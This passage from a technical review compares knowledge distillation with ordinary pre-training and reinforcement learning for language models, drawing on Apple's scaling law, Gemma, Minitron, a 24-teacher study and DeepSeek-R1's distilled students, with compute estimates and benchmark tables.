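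Suppose the 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion tokens, and its 8-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 160 billion. By the rules of thumb, student training takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, teacher inference 1.6 × 10²¹ and teacher training 7.7 × 10²¹. The first formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.00, which is close to ideal for this student, so the student reaches a loss of 2.20. The table shows what ordinary pre-training could achieve with the same compute.

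| Scenario | Total FLOPs | Tokens for ordinary pre-training | Predicted loss without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion | 2.24 |
| Teacher inference | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 370 billion | 2.17 |
| Teacher pre-training | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 trillion | 2.13 |
| Teacher pre-training and inference | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6 trillion | 2.13 |

The distilled student outperforms the pre-trained model only in the first row. In the second, running the teacher takes too much compute. Ordinary pre-training would need about 190 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.20, so distillation saves about 90 billion student tokens, or 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, but teacher inference uses three times that much. To break even, a teacher with the same loss as the current one could have at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and it would need far more than 160 billion training tokens to reach that loss.

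Busbridge and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they search for the best recipe in each scenario. If the only teacher compute counted is inference, the teacher should be small and trained for as long as possible. If only teacher training is counted, the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best, because running a large teacher then adds nothing to the compute total.

The best case also leaves out the storage needed for the teacher's probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, the full set takes about 129 kilobytes for every token of text. Storing it for all of C4 would take an estimated 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. Keeping only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens raised the students' loss by 0.11. But when the actual next token also made up 30% of the training target, the loss was within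 0.01 of the result with full probabilities. Storing the teacher's output is therefore practical with this mixed target, but not with the pure distillation used for the scaling law.

### Which method wins

Not counting the compute used to train the teacher, distillation reaches a given loss with less compute than pre-training over a wide range of budgets. In a presentation of the work, Busbridge and colleagues reported recipes up to three times as efficient as the best ordinary pre-training, in both compute and data. The advantage disappears once the budget is large enough, but it lasts to higher budgets for larger students. Larger models take longer to approach their lowest achievable loss, which gives a teacher more time to speed them up.

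The teacher also has to be good enough for the student. In the experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, the 198-million-parameter student did better with every teacher than it would have alone, but the 1.82-billion-parameter student benefited only from teachers trained with 10²¹ FLOPs, the largest of the four budgets.

With enough text, ordinary pre-training always catches up with distillation. The best loss a model can reach depends on its size, and a teacher doesn't change what functions a 1-billion-parameter network can represent. Distillation reaches the same limit only if the teacher is exactly right for the student, and otherwise ends at a higher loss. For the example student with a teacher whose loss is 2.00, the formulas predict a loss of about 2.14 for both methods at 1 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the most efficient method may be to start with distillation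 and switch to ordinary pre-training later, but they didn't test this.

When the compute count includes teacher training, ordinary pre-training did better than distillation for every student size the researchers examined, until budgets were so large that the two methods came out about equal. The abstract of the final version, published at a machine learning conference in July 2025, calls ordinary pre-training "generally preferable" in this case. The researchers argue that any other result would be surprising, because it would mean that training through a teacher works better than training directly on the goal. This argument is reasonable, but the fitted law is stronger support, since ordinary training doesn't necessarily make the best possible use of every FLOP.

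The result is different for a developer who wants the teacher anyway, either to serve to users or to distill into a family of models, because only part of the compute used to train the teacher then counts toward each student.

The researchers also worked out how best to divide the compute in the worst case, where all of the teacher's compute counts toward a single student's total.

| Student size | Total compute | Best division |
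|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Up to about 10²¹ FLOPs | Mostly teacher training |
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Above about 10²⁵ FLOPs | Student training and teacher inference equally, with much less for teacher training |
| Above about 10 billion parameters | Up to about 10²¹ FLOPs | Mostly student training |
| Above about 10 billion parameters | Above about 10²⁵ FLOPs | Equally between student training, teacher inference and teacher training |

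As the budget grows, the best number of student tokens rises faster than the best number of teacher tokens. The teacher has to score every student token, so a large teacher takes more and more compute to run. The best teacher therefore grows only until it is slightly larger than the student, and any further improvement comes from training it for longer. The rows for 10²⁵ FLOPs extrapolate far beyond the study's range, since training a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 512 billion tokens, the study's upper limits, would take only about 4 × 10²² FLOPs.

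### Students with a lower loss than their teacher

Some students reached a lower loss than their teacher when they were larger than the teacher and had enough compute. This happened with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. With still more tokens, the student's loss rose until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, so with enough examples it also copies the teacher's mistakes.

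The distillation formula can't reproduce these cases because every factor in the shortfall is positive, so it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues don't explain why the student outperforms the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives an explanation for much simpler, linear models. In those models, a limit on resources keeps the student from copying the teacher too closely, and the student improves on the teacher only if the amount of teacher-labeled data falls within a certain range. The rise in loss that the Apple researchers measured fits this explanation, although the result may not apply to language models.

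### From loss to reasoning

The law predicts loss on web text, and the study provides almost no evidence about reasoning. Most of the models scored close to random on GSM8K, a math test, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which Busbridge and colleagues attribute to training on C4. On easier English tests, such as choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, scores followed the loss closely. A lower loss would plausibly also help with math, given better training text, but the experiments can't show by how much.

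None of the students trained on text written by the teacher, so the law doesn't cover students that learn from reasoning traces. The researchers expect their broader findings to apply there too but say they can't be sure, and they cite the students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as an example still to be tested. The law also doesn't carry over directly to students that learn from their own text. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits separate curves for that case and compares training objectives at equal KL divergence, because different objectives can reach the same divergence with different amounts of compute.

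Two students with the same loss may also have learned different things. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained small students on a collection of Shakespeare's text and measured how often they agreed with the teacher when it was right and when it was wrong. Larger students picked up more from the teacher, but the teacher's errors transferred most strongly. The experiment was tiny for language models, but it shows that average loss doesn't always show what a student has copied.

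### Later objections and extensions

Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, object that comparisons at equal compute don't reflect the way many developers work. They write that developers can save the teacher's probabilities while training it, or compute them on cheaper hardware than training needs. They expect good text to become scarcer than compute, so they think the important comparison is between students trained on the same text.

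Much of this objection concerns which scenario is typical. A developer with saved probabilities is in Apple's best case, where Busbridge and colleagues also find that distillation beats pre-training at modest budgets. Cheaper hardware can make a FLOP of inference cost less money than a FLOP of training, a difference that a count of FLOPs leaves out.

Goyal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, with and without the teacher. The distilled student generally did better on standard benchmarks. Apple's formulas predict almost the same loss for both methods at these sizes, so the result is somewhat more favorable to distillation than the formulas are. The two studies used different training text. Goyal and colleagues also included the actual next token in the training target, but the Apple group had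 found that doing so makes little difference.

Goyal and colleagues also found a benefit that average loss doesn't capture. They trained students with 1 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. On GSM8K, the distilled student had about the same pass@1 as an ordinary model pre-trained without a teacher, but with 16 attempts it solved 27% of the problems, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. The distilled student matched an ordinary model trained on twice as much text.

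The ordinary model trained on twice as much text as the student but still used less compute than distillation did in total. Training the student took about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and scoring its text with the teacher took another 2 × 10²¹. With the same total compute, the ordinary model could have trained on about 460 billion tokens instead of 250 billion. The result therefore shows that distillation needs less text, but it shows a saving in compute only if the teacher's scoring is not counted.

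Goyal and colleagues attribute the benefit to the soft targets, which they study in a simple model where each token depends only on the one before it. After "I work at", where many words are possible, an ordinary model needs about p/ε² times as many examples as a distilled one, where p is the number of possible continuations and ε is the error allowed. After "2+3=", only one token is correct, so the teacher's probabilities add no information and may introduce noise by giving some weight to wrong answers.

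The same mechanism would explain a weakness of the distilled students. When trained on the full 1 trillion tokens, they did worse than ordinarily trained models at finding a fact in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. Both tasks depend on copying a specific token from earlier in the text. Dropping the teacher's signal for the 15% of tokens on which it was most certain recovered part of the lost performance. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' observation that their smallest students matched the teacher least well where it was most confident.

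Goyal and colleagues also found a limit to the rule that only the teacher's loss matters. They compared a base model with two versions of it, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version produced the best students in math, programming and even general benchmarks, although a base model is closer to what the students were learning to do. A teacher's loss on ordinary text therefore probably doesn't fully measure how useful it is for teaching reasoning.

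The case for distillation is stronger when training text is the only limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the same text and averaged their logits. They then distilled this ensemble into a single 300-million-parameter student, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. Even a student distilled from one teacher of its own size had a lower loss than that teacher.

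Apple's law doesn't cover the case where developers run out of new text, because it assumes that a model trained without a teacher can use extra compute to train on more text. Kim and colleagues found that repeating the same text too many times eventually made their models worse. They cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. If that continues, developers will more often have spare compute for a teacher but no new text to use it on.

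## Gemma 2, Minitron and a test of 24 teachers: pre-training gains on benchmarks

Apple's scaling law predicts loss on web text, not benchmark scores. Google and NVIDIA had already published benchmark scores in 2024 for models distilled during pre-training, and two Princeton researchers compared 24 teachers in 2026. Most of the students did better with a teacher than without one.

These comparisons mainly train the distilled student and the ordinary model on the same amount of text, so the teacher's compute is extra. In a compute-matched comparison, the ordinary model would use that extra compute to train on more text. Scoring a token with the teacher takes a third as much compute per parameter as training the student on it, so a teacher three times the student's size doubles the compute per token.

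### Gemma 2 and its successors

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma team presented three open models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team trained the largest without distillation on 13 trillion tokens, and distilled the 9-billion model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2-billion model on 2 trillion. Small models had been improving mainly because developers trained them for longer, and the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the best results by 1 or 2%. Google hoped that training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token could substitute for additional text it didn't have.

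To test this, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks, which the team didn't name, was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. By the usual rules of thumb, training the student took 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and running the teacher took another 7 × 10²¹. With that much compute in total, the ordinary model could have trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The team didn't report that comparison, but the ordinary model had already trained on ten times the most efficient amount of text for its size, so doubling the text might have added less than the teacher did.

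They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 17 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Distillation from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with 1 billion.

The 400-million-parameter student therefore matched an ordinary model two and a half times its size. Training the student took about 2.7 times as much compute per token as training the larger model, because most of the compute went into running the teacher. The student uses less compute for each token it generates, but this saving offsets the extra training compute only after it has generated about nine tokens for every token it trained on.

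The released 2-billion-parameter model also beat the first Gemma model of that size overall, despite training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. Its score on the math test GSM8K was higher (24.3%, up from 15.1%), but its score on the programming test HumanEval was slightly lower (20.1%, down from 22.0%). Google's team credits distillation with the overall improvement, but it also changed the network's design, so the comparison of the two models trained on 500 billion tokens each is better evidence.

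The 27-billion-parameter model was the teacher for the 9-billion-parameter model. Running the teacher over the student's text took about as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher had taken about five times as much as training the student. Google wanted to release the larger model anyway, so it would be unfair to count all of the teacher's training compute toward the student.

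In 2025, Google extended distillation to every model in the Gemma 3 family, including the one with 27 billion parameters, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). For each position in the text, the team sampled 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and set the probabilities of the rest of the 262,000-token vocabulary to zero. This probably loses little, since Goyal and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling more than 128 tokens.

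The Gemma 3 team also trained one student with a small teacher and a large one. The small teacher was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. This fits Apple's finding that the best teacher depends on how good the student could become on its own.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 20.8% for the largest Gemma 3 model. This gain is poor evidence about distillation in pre-training, because only Gemma 4 generates a reasoning trace before answering.

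### Minitron: cutting the student out of the teacher

Google's students started with random parameters. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA instead made the student by pruning the teacher, which means removing parts of it. The teacher was Nemotron-4 15B, which NVIDIA had trained on 8 trillion tokens.

They first ran the teacher on 1,024 samples of text and recorded how strongly each part of the network responded, including neurons, attention heads and the individual numbers in the vectors that pass between layers. They then removed the parts with the weakest responses. To choose among 15 possible shapes for a model with about 8 billion parameters, they trained each one briefly, on 1.8 billion tokens, and kept the best.

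Finally, they trained the chosen model on 94 billion tokens to match the original model's probabilities, using forward KL and ignoring the actual next token. They pruned the 8-billion-parameter student again to make a 4-billion-parameter model, with the 15-billion-parameter model still as the teacher.

Pruning gives the student a large head start. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, a pruned model with about 8 billion parameters had a loss of 2.05, compared with 3.95 for a similar model that started from random parameters. The student's token count excludes the 8 trillion tokens used to train the teacher, even though the student inherits much of what the teacher learned from them.

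| Model | Own training tokens | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B, the teacher | 8 trillion | 66.6% | 48.5% |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | 63.8% | 51.3% |
| Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8 trillion | 54.7% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| Minitron 4B | 94 billion | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 57.5% | 55% |
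| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 7 trillion | 56.5% | 58.5% |

NVIDIA's best-known claim is that each additional model needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. The figure comes from comparing Minitron 8B with Nemotron-3 8B. Minitron also performed much better, but Nemotron-3 belonged to an earlier generation, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effects of other changes between generations.

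The 4-billion-parameter student kept most of the teacher's general knowledge but only half of its math score. Phi-2 and the small Qwen2 model are even smaller, yet both scored more than twice as high as the student on GSM8K. Muralidharan and colleagues regard such models as specialists that do well only on some tasks. Still, for a small model that has to do math, the choice of training text seems to matter more than having a general-purpose teacher.

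The saving in compute is much smaller than 40-fold when the count covers the whole family. Muralidharan and colleagues put one training step at 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 8-billion one and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the 4-billion one. If all three trained for equally long, pruning would save a factor of

(4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2) / (4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40) = 1.8

This sum leaves out the compute for running the teacher, but including it changes the factor only to 1.77. Even if the two smaller models took no compute, the factor would be 1.84, because the largest model still needs training. For a developer who already has that model, each additional model takes about 25 times less compute than training from scratch at 8 billion parameters and 18 times less at 4 billion, including teacher inference. Searching for the best shape adds roughly a third to the retraining compute.

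A separate experiment shows how much of the benefit comes from pruning and how much from the teacher's probabilities. All the models in the table have about 4 billion parameters. Compute is relative to ordinary training on 150 billion tokens, which counts as 1, and is calculated from NVIDIA's figures per step.

| Starting point and training | Tokens | Compute | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
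| Random, ordinary | 150 billion | 1.0 | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random, ordinary | 400 billion | 2.7 | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Pruned from 15 billion, ordinary | 150 billion | 1.0 | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15 billion, distilled | 100 billion | 1.5 | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from 8 billion, distilled | 100 billion | 1.5 | 52.0% | 42.5% |

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, pruning added almost 5 points and distillation almost nothing. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, only the distilled models did clearly better than chance. Muralidharan and colleagues describe the runs with 100 billion and 150 billion tokens as equal in compute, but by their figures the distilled ones used about 1.5 times as much. Training from scratch stayed near chance on MMLU even with 2.7 units of compute, so this difference doesn't explain its poor result. But the runs don't show how a pruned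 model would have done with 50% more ordinary training.

NVIDIA soon applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose training Meta had already paid for. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes the two resulting 4-billion-parameter students. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) used the same method and loss to compress a Polish language model.

### One student and 24 teachers

Google and NVIDIA always used a teacher larger than the student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested whether the teacher has to be larger. They trained 24 teachers, using four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of text, from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. Each teacher then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size without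 a teacher, on the same text in the same order.

The student learned from both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token. For every teacher, Lu and Liu tried six values between 0.2 and 1 for λ, the weight on the teacher, and reported the best result. They measured perplexity on unseen FineWeb-Edu text and on 11 other collections, including news, law, code and math. They also measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks.

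The table shows relative gains in benchmark accuracy over the ordinary model. That model averaged 40.1%, so a gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 percentage points.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
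| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Even the smallest teacher helped once it had trained on 30 billion tokens, fewer than the student would train on. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student also helped, though it differed from the ordinary model only in its random seed. It raised the student's accuracy by 1.5% and reduced its perplexity by 3.5% on the other collections and 1.0% on FineWeb-Edu. Kim and colleagues had also found that a student could improve on a teacher of its own size.

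The accuracy gains from weak teachers are small enough to be chance. Lu and Liu trained a model of each size on 50 billion tokens twice, once as a teacher and once as a baseline, and the average accuracy of the two runs differed by up to 0.7 points, or 1.7%. They also chose the best of six values of λ on the same tests, which inflates the distilled students' scores. Perplexity varied by only about 1% between runs, so the equal teacher's 3.5% gain on other collections is more convincing.

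Weak teachers help only if the student also learns from the real text. With λ at 1, which removes the real text from the loss, the equal teacher made the student's perplexity on FineWeb-Edu 5.9% worse. With the most-trained 8-billion-parameter teachers, the choice of λ mattered much less. This may be why Apple's researchers, who usually used stronger teachers, saw little effect from dropping the real text.

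At the other end of the range, more teacher training stopped helping. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the gain in accuracy fell from 4.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to 2.8% with the 8-billion one. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's fit with the student matters more than its strength. The plateau is clear, but the decline is less certain. When they chose one λ per teacher for all the tests, the gains were 3.2% and 2.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

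Distillation lowered perplexity more on unfamiliar text collections (by up to 8.9%) than on FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text the student had trained on (by up to 4.3%). Some weak teachers made the student worse on FineWeb-Edu but better on the other collections. In a test with larger students, for example, the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher raised an 8-billion-parameter student's perplexity by 3.2% on FineWeb-Edu but lowered it by 1.4% on the other collections. A teacher's loss on its own training text is therefore not enough to judge its value, although it predicted the students' improvement on that same text well.

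Lu and Liu examined which tokens accounted for the gains. They counted a token as known to a model if it was among the model's ten most likely choices. Distillation made almost no difference on the roughly 68% of tokens that both the teacher and the ordinary model knew. The student's perplexity improved by 30 to 40% on the 2 to 5% of tokens that only the teacher knew, but worsened by 55 to 65% on the 2 to 4% that only the ordinary model knew. Including the real text in the loss limits this damage, which explains why a mixture usually works best.

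Part of this pattern would appear without any teaching. If researchers select the tokens that one model got wrong, a second model trained separately will tend to do better on them, because some of the first model's errors were due to chance. This objection applies less to the finding that stronger teachers correctly predict more of the tokens that the student would otherwise miss.

In longer training runs, with the teachers, student and ordinary model all trained on 300 billion tokens, the two larger teachers still raised accuracy by more than 3%, though they improved perplexity on FineWeb-Edu by only 0.9%. The student answered all 15 benchmarks by scoring the probability of each answer option, without writing out any working, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning over many steps.

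### Spending the teacher's compute on more text

Lu and Liu compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the distilled models used more compute. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher raises the compute per training token by a third, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher raises it to about 2.6 times what the student uses alone. Lu and Liu's results for ordinary models trained on more text can be used to estimate what the same compute would have achieved without a teacher.

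The table gives a rough calculation of this kind, which Lu and Liu don't make themselves. It uses the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, counts only the compute for running them, and interpolates between the ordinary model's published scores at 50, 80, 100 and 300 billion tokens. "Other text" means the reduction in perplexity on the 11 other collections.

| Teacher size | Total compute per token | Text for the same compute | Accuracy: teacher | Accuracy: more text | Other text: teacher | Other text: more text |
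|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.14 times | 57 billion tokens | 1.5% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.33 times | 67 billion tokens | 4.3% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 3.8 billion | 1.75 times | 87 billion tokens | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 8 billion | 2.57 times | 128 billion tokens | 2.8% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 13% |

For the two larger teachers, spending the compute on more text would have worked better. Even the best results with any 8-billion-parameter teacher, 4.3% for accuracy and 8.9% for other text, are below what training on 128 billion tokens would give. The two smaller teachers did better than more text would have, although their lead in accuracy is within the variation between runs. This agrees with Apple's advice to use a small teacher and train for longer when inference is the only teacher compute counted.

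However, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher is the same size as the student and scores higher on the benchmarks (43.2%, compared with about 41.8%), so a developer who has this teacher could use it instead. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher is more practical because it is smaller than the student and adds only 14% to the compute.

Counting the teacher's training reverses even these results. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens took six times as much compute as training the student. Using that compute to train the ordinary model instead would raise its accuracy by almost 8%.

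### Copying and repeated sampling

The token-matched comparison is the right one for a developer who is short of new text, as Goyal and colleagues expect many to be. But an average over benchmarks can hide the two effects they found, weaker copying from earlier text and more problems solved over repeated attempts.

Language models appear to copy with induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. Goyal and colleagues studied these heads in a small artificial language with a special trigger token. The token after the trigger stays the same within a sequence but changes from sequence to sequence, so a model can predict it only by looking back. In their experiments, noise in an imperfect teacher's probabilities slowed the student's learning of this pattern.

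In their larger models, the weakness appeared only once the student had trained on the same 1 trillion tokens as the teacher. After 125 billion tokens, the distilled student still did better on tests of copying than a model trained without distillation, probably because the teacher had trained on more examples. Even after 1 trillion tokens, the student remained better at ordinary reading comprehension.

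The distilled student's advantage across 16 attempts also held when the teacher had trained on the same text, so it didn't depend on the teacher having seen more data. When training gave equal weight to the teacher and the real text, the distilled student did slightly worse than an ordinary model on the first attempt but clearly better across 16.

Goyal and colleagues explain the difference with a question that has more than one possible answer. Suppose the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that always answers A has a pass@1 of 60%, and more attempts never help it. A model that answers A and B equally often has a pass@1 of only 50%, but reaches 75% with two attempts and 94% with four. In general, the best odds of answering A over B with k attempts are

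(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/(k − 1))

With two attempts, this gives 60% to 40%, and with 16 the split is almost even. With one attempt, a model only has to pick the more likely answer, but with several it needs a good estimate of the probabilities, which a teacher supplies. The example fits math only loosely, because a math problem usually has one right answer that can be reached in different ways.

Students that had learned more from the teacher in pre-training kept their advantage when allowed many attempts, even after fine-tuning on reasoning data. This could make them better starting points for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one.

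## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models against reinforcement learning on the same base

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek trained these students on text generated by R1, which Apple's scaling law doesn't cover. It also trained the base model of one student with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The distilled student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

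Other groups have since improved the reinforcement learning, but it still performs worse than distillation on the same base. The best results have come from applying reinforcement learning to an already distilled student.

### How DeepSeek made the students

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the teacher started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to this base. It used simple rules to grade 16 answers to each question and trained the model to favor those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

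For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate a much larger training set. Fine-tuning on that set and a second round of reinforcement learning produced R1, which scored 79.8%.

The students learned from the same training set of 804,745 samples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 are reasoning samples, mostly in math and programming. An intermediate version of R1, not the finished model, generated several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones and removed traces that were hard to read. This intermediate version scored 74.0% on AIME. The other 200,000 samples cover tasks such as writing and translation, and many come from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

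DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on this set for two to three passes with the ordinary next-token loss, without using the teacher's probabilities. It left out reinforcement learning, which it expected to improve the students substantially, to show what distillation could do alone.

### The same base with and without a teacher

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy, named Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, by reinforcement learning on math, programming and science questions. This training ran for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 samples.

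| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, which reduces the margin of error from sampling to about two points, so chance can't explain a gap of 25.6 points. The gap on MATH-500 is small because both models are close to the maximum score.

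DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B. That model was released before o1, so its training text couldn't have included traces from reasoning models like o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base.

How well reinforcement learning works seems to depend heavily on the base model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, also with 512 answers per step, and scored about 31 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

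Distillation depends less on the size of the base model than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 671-billion-parameter base on the 800,000 samples, and the resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME before the last round of reinforcement learning. That was only 5.5 points more than the 32-billion-parameter student.

### What the comparison leaves out

DeepSeek reports using 147,000 GPU hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips to produce R1, at a cost of $294,000 at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, training R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the training set took 5,000. The total doesn't include pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb.

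DeepSeek didn't publish the GPU hours for fine-tuning the students or for training Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. The size of the training set implies that fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Reinforcement learning on the same base model meant generating over 5 million answers and training on them. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly three times as much as fine-tuning.

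The difference in GPU hours was probably larger, because a model has to write its answers one token at a time. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed the DeepScaleR model, estimated that repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 chips, an older type. Alibaba's Qwen3 team later published a direct comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model, in which a different kind of distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920.

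Dividing R1's 147,000 hours equally among six students adds 24,500 hours to each. Distillation could therefore still take less compute than running reinforcement learning separately on every student, if the teacher's pre-training is left out. That pre-training took more than a thousand times as much compute as fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student, so if it counts toward the students, distillation used far more compute. But DeepSeek, like Google with Gemma 2, wanted to release the teacher anyway, so only part of the teacher's compute should count. DeepSeek's figures also leave out the students' own pre-training, which Alibaba and Meta had done, but this doesn't affect the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which needed the same pre-training as the distilled student.

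### Small students against much larger models

DeepSeek pointed out that its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, outscored leading closed models in math. The table compares all six students with two of those models and with R1.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
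| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
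| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but scored 16 points lower on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Its GPQA Diamond score was only about 9 points above guessing. Similarly, in 2023, small specialist models beat general-purpose models on the tasks they were specialized for. This model was specialized before distillation, because Alibaba had already trained its base, Qwen2.5-Math, for mathematics.

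The 7-billion-parameter student also started from a math model. It scored 5 points higher on AIME than the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, which started from a general base, but the two were about equal on GPQA Diamond, and the Llama student was slightly better on LiveCodeBench. The math base therefore helped somewhat with math but can't explain most of the gain. The students with 14 billion or more parameters beat GPT-4o on all four tests, but none matched R1 on any of them.

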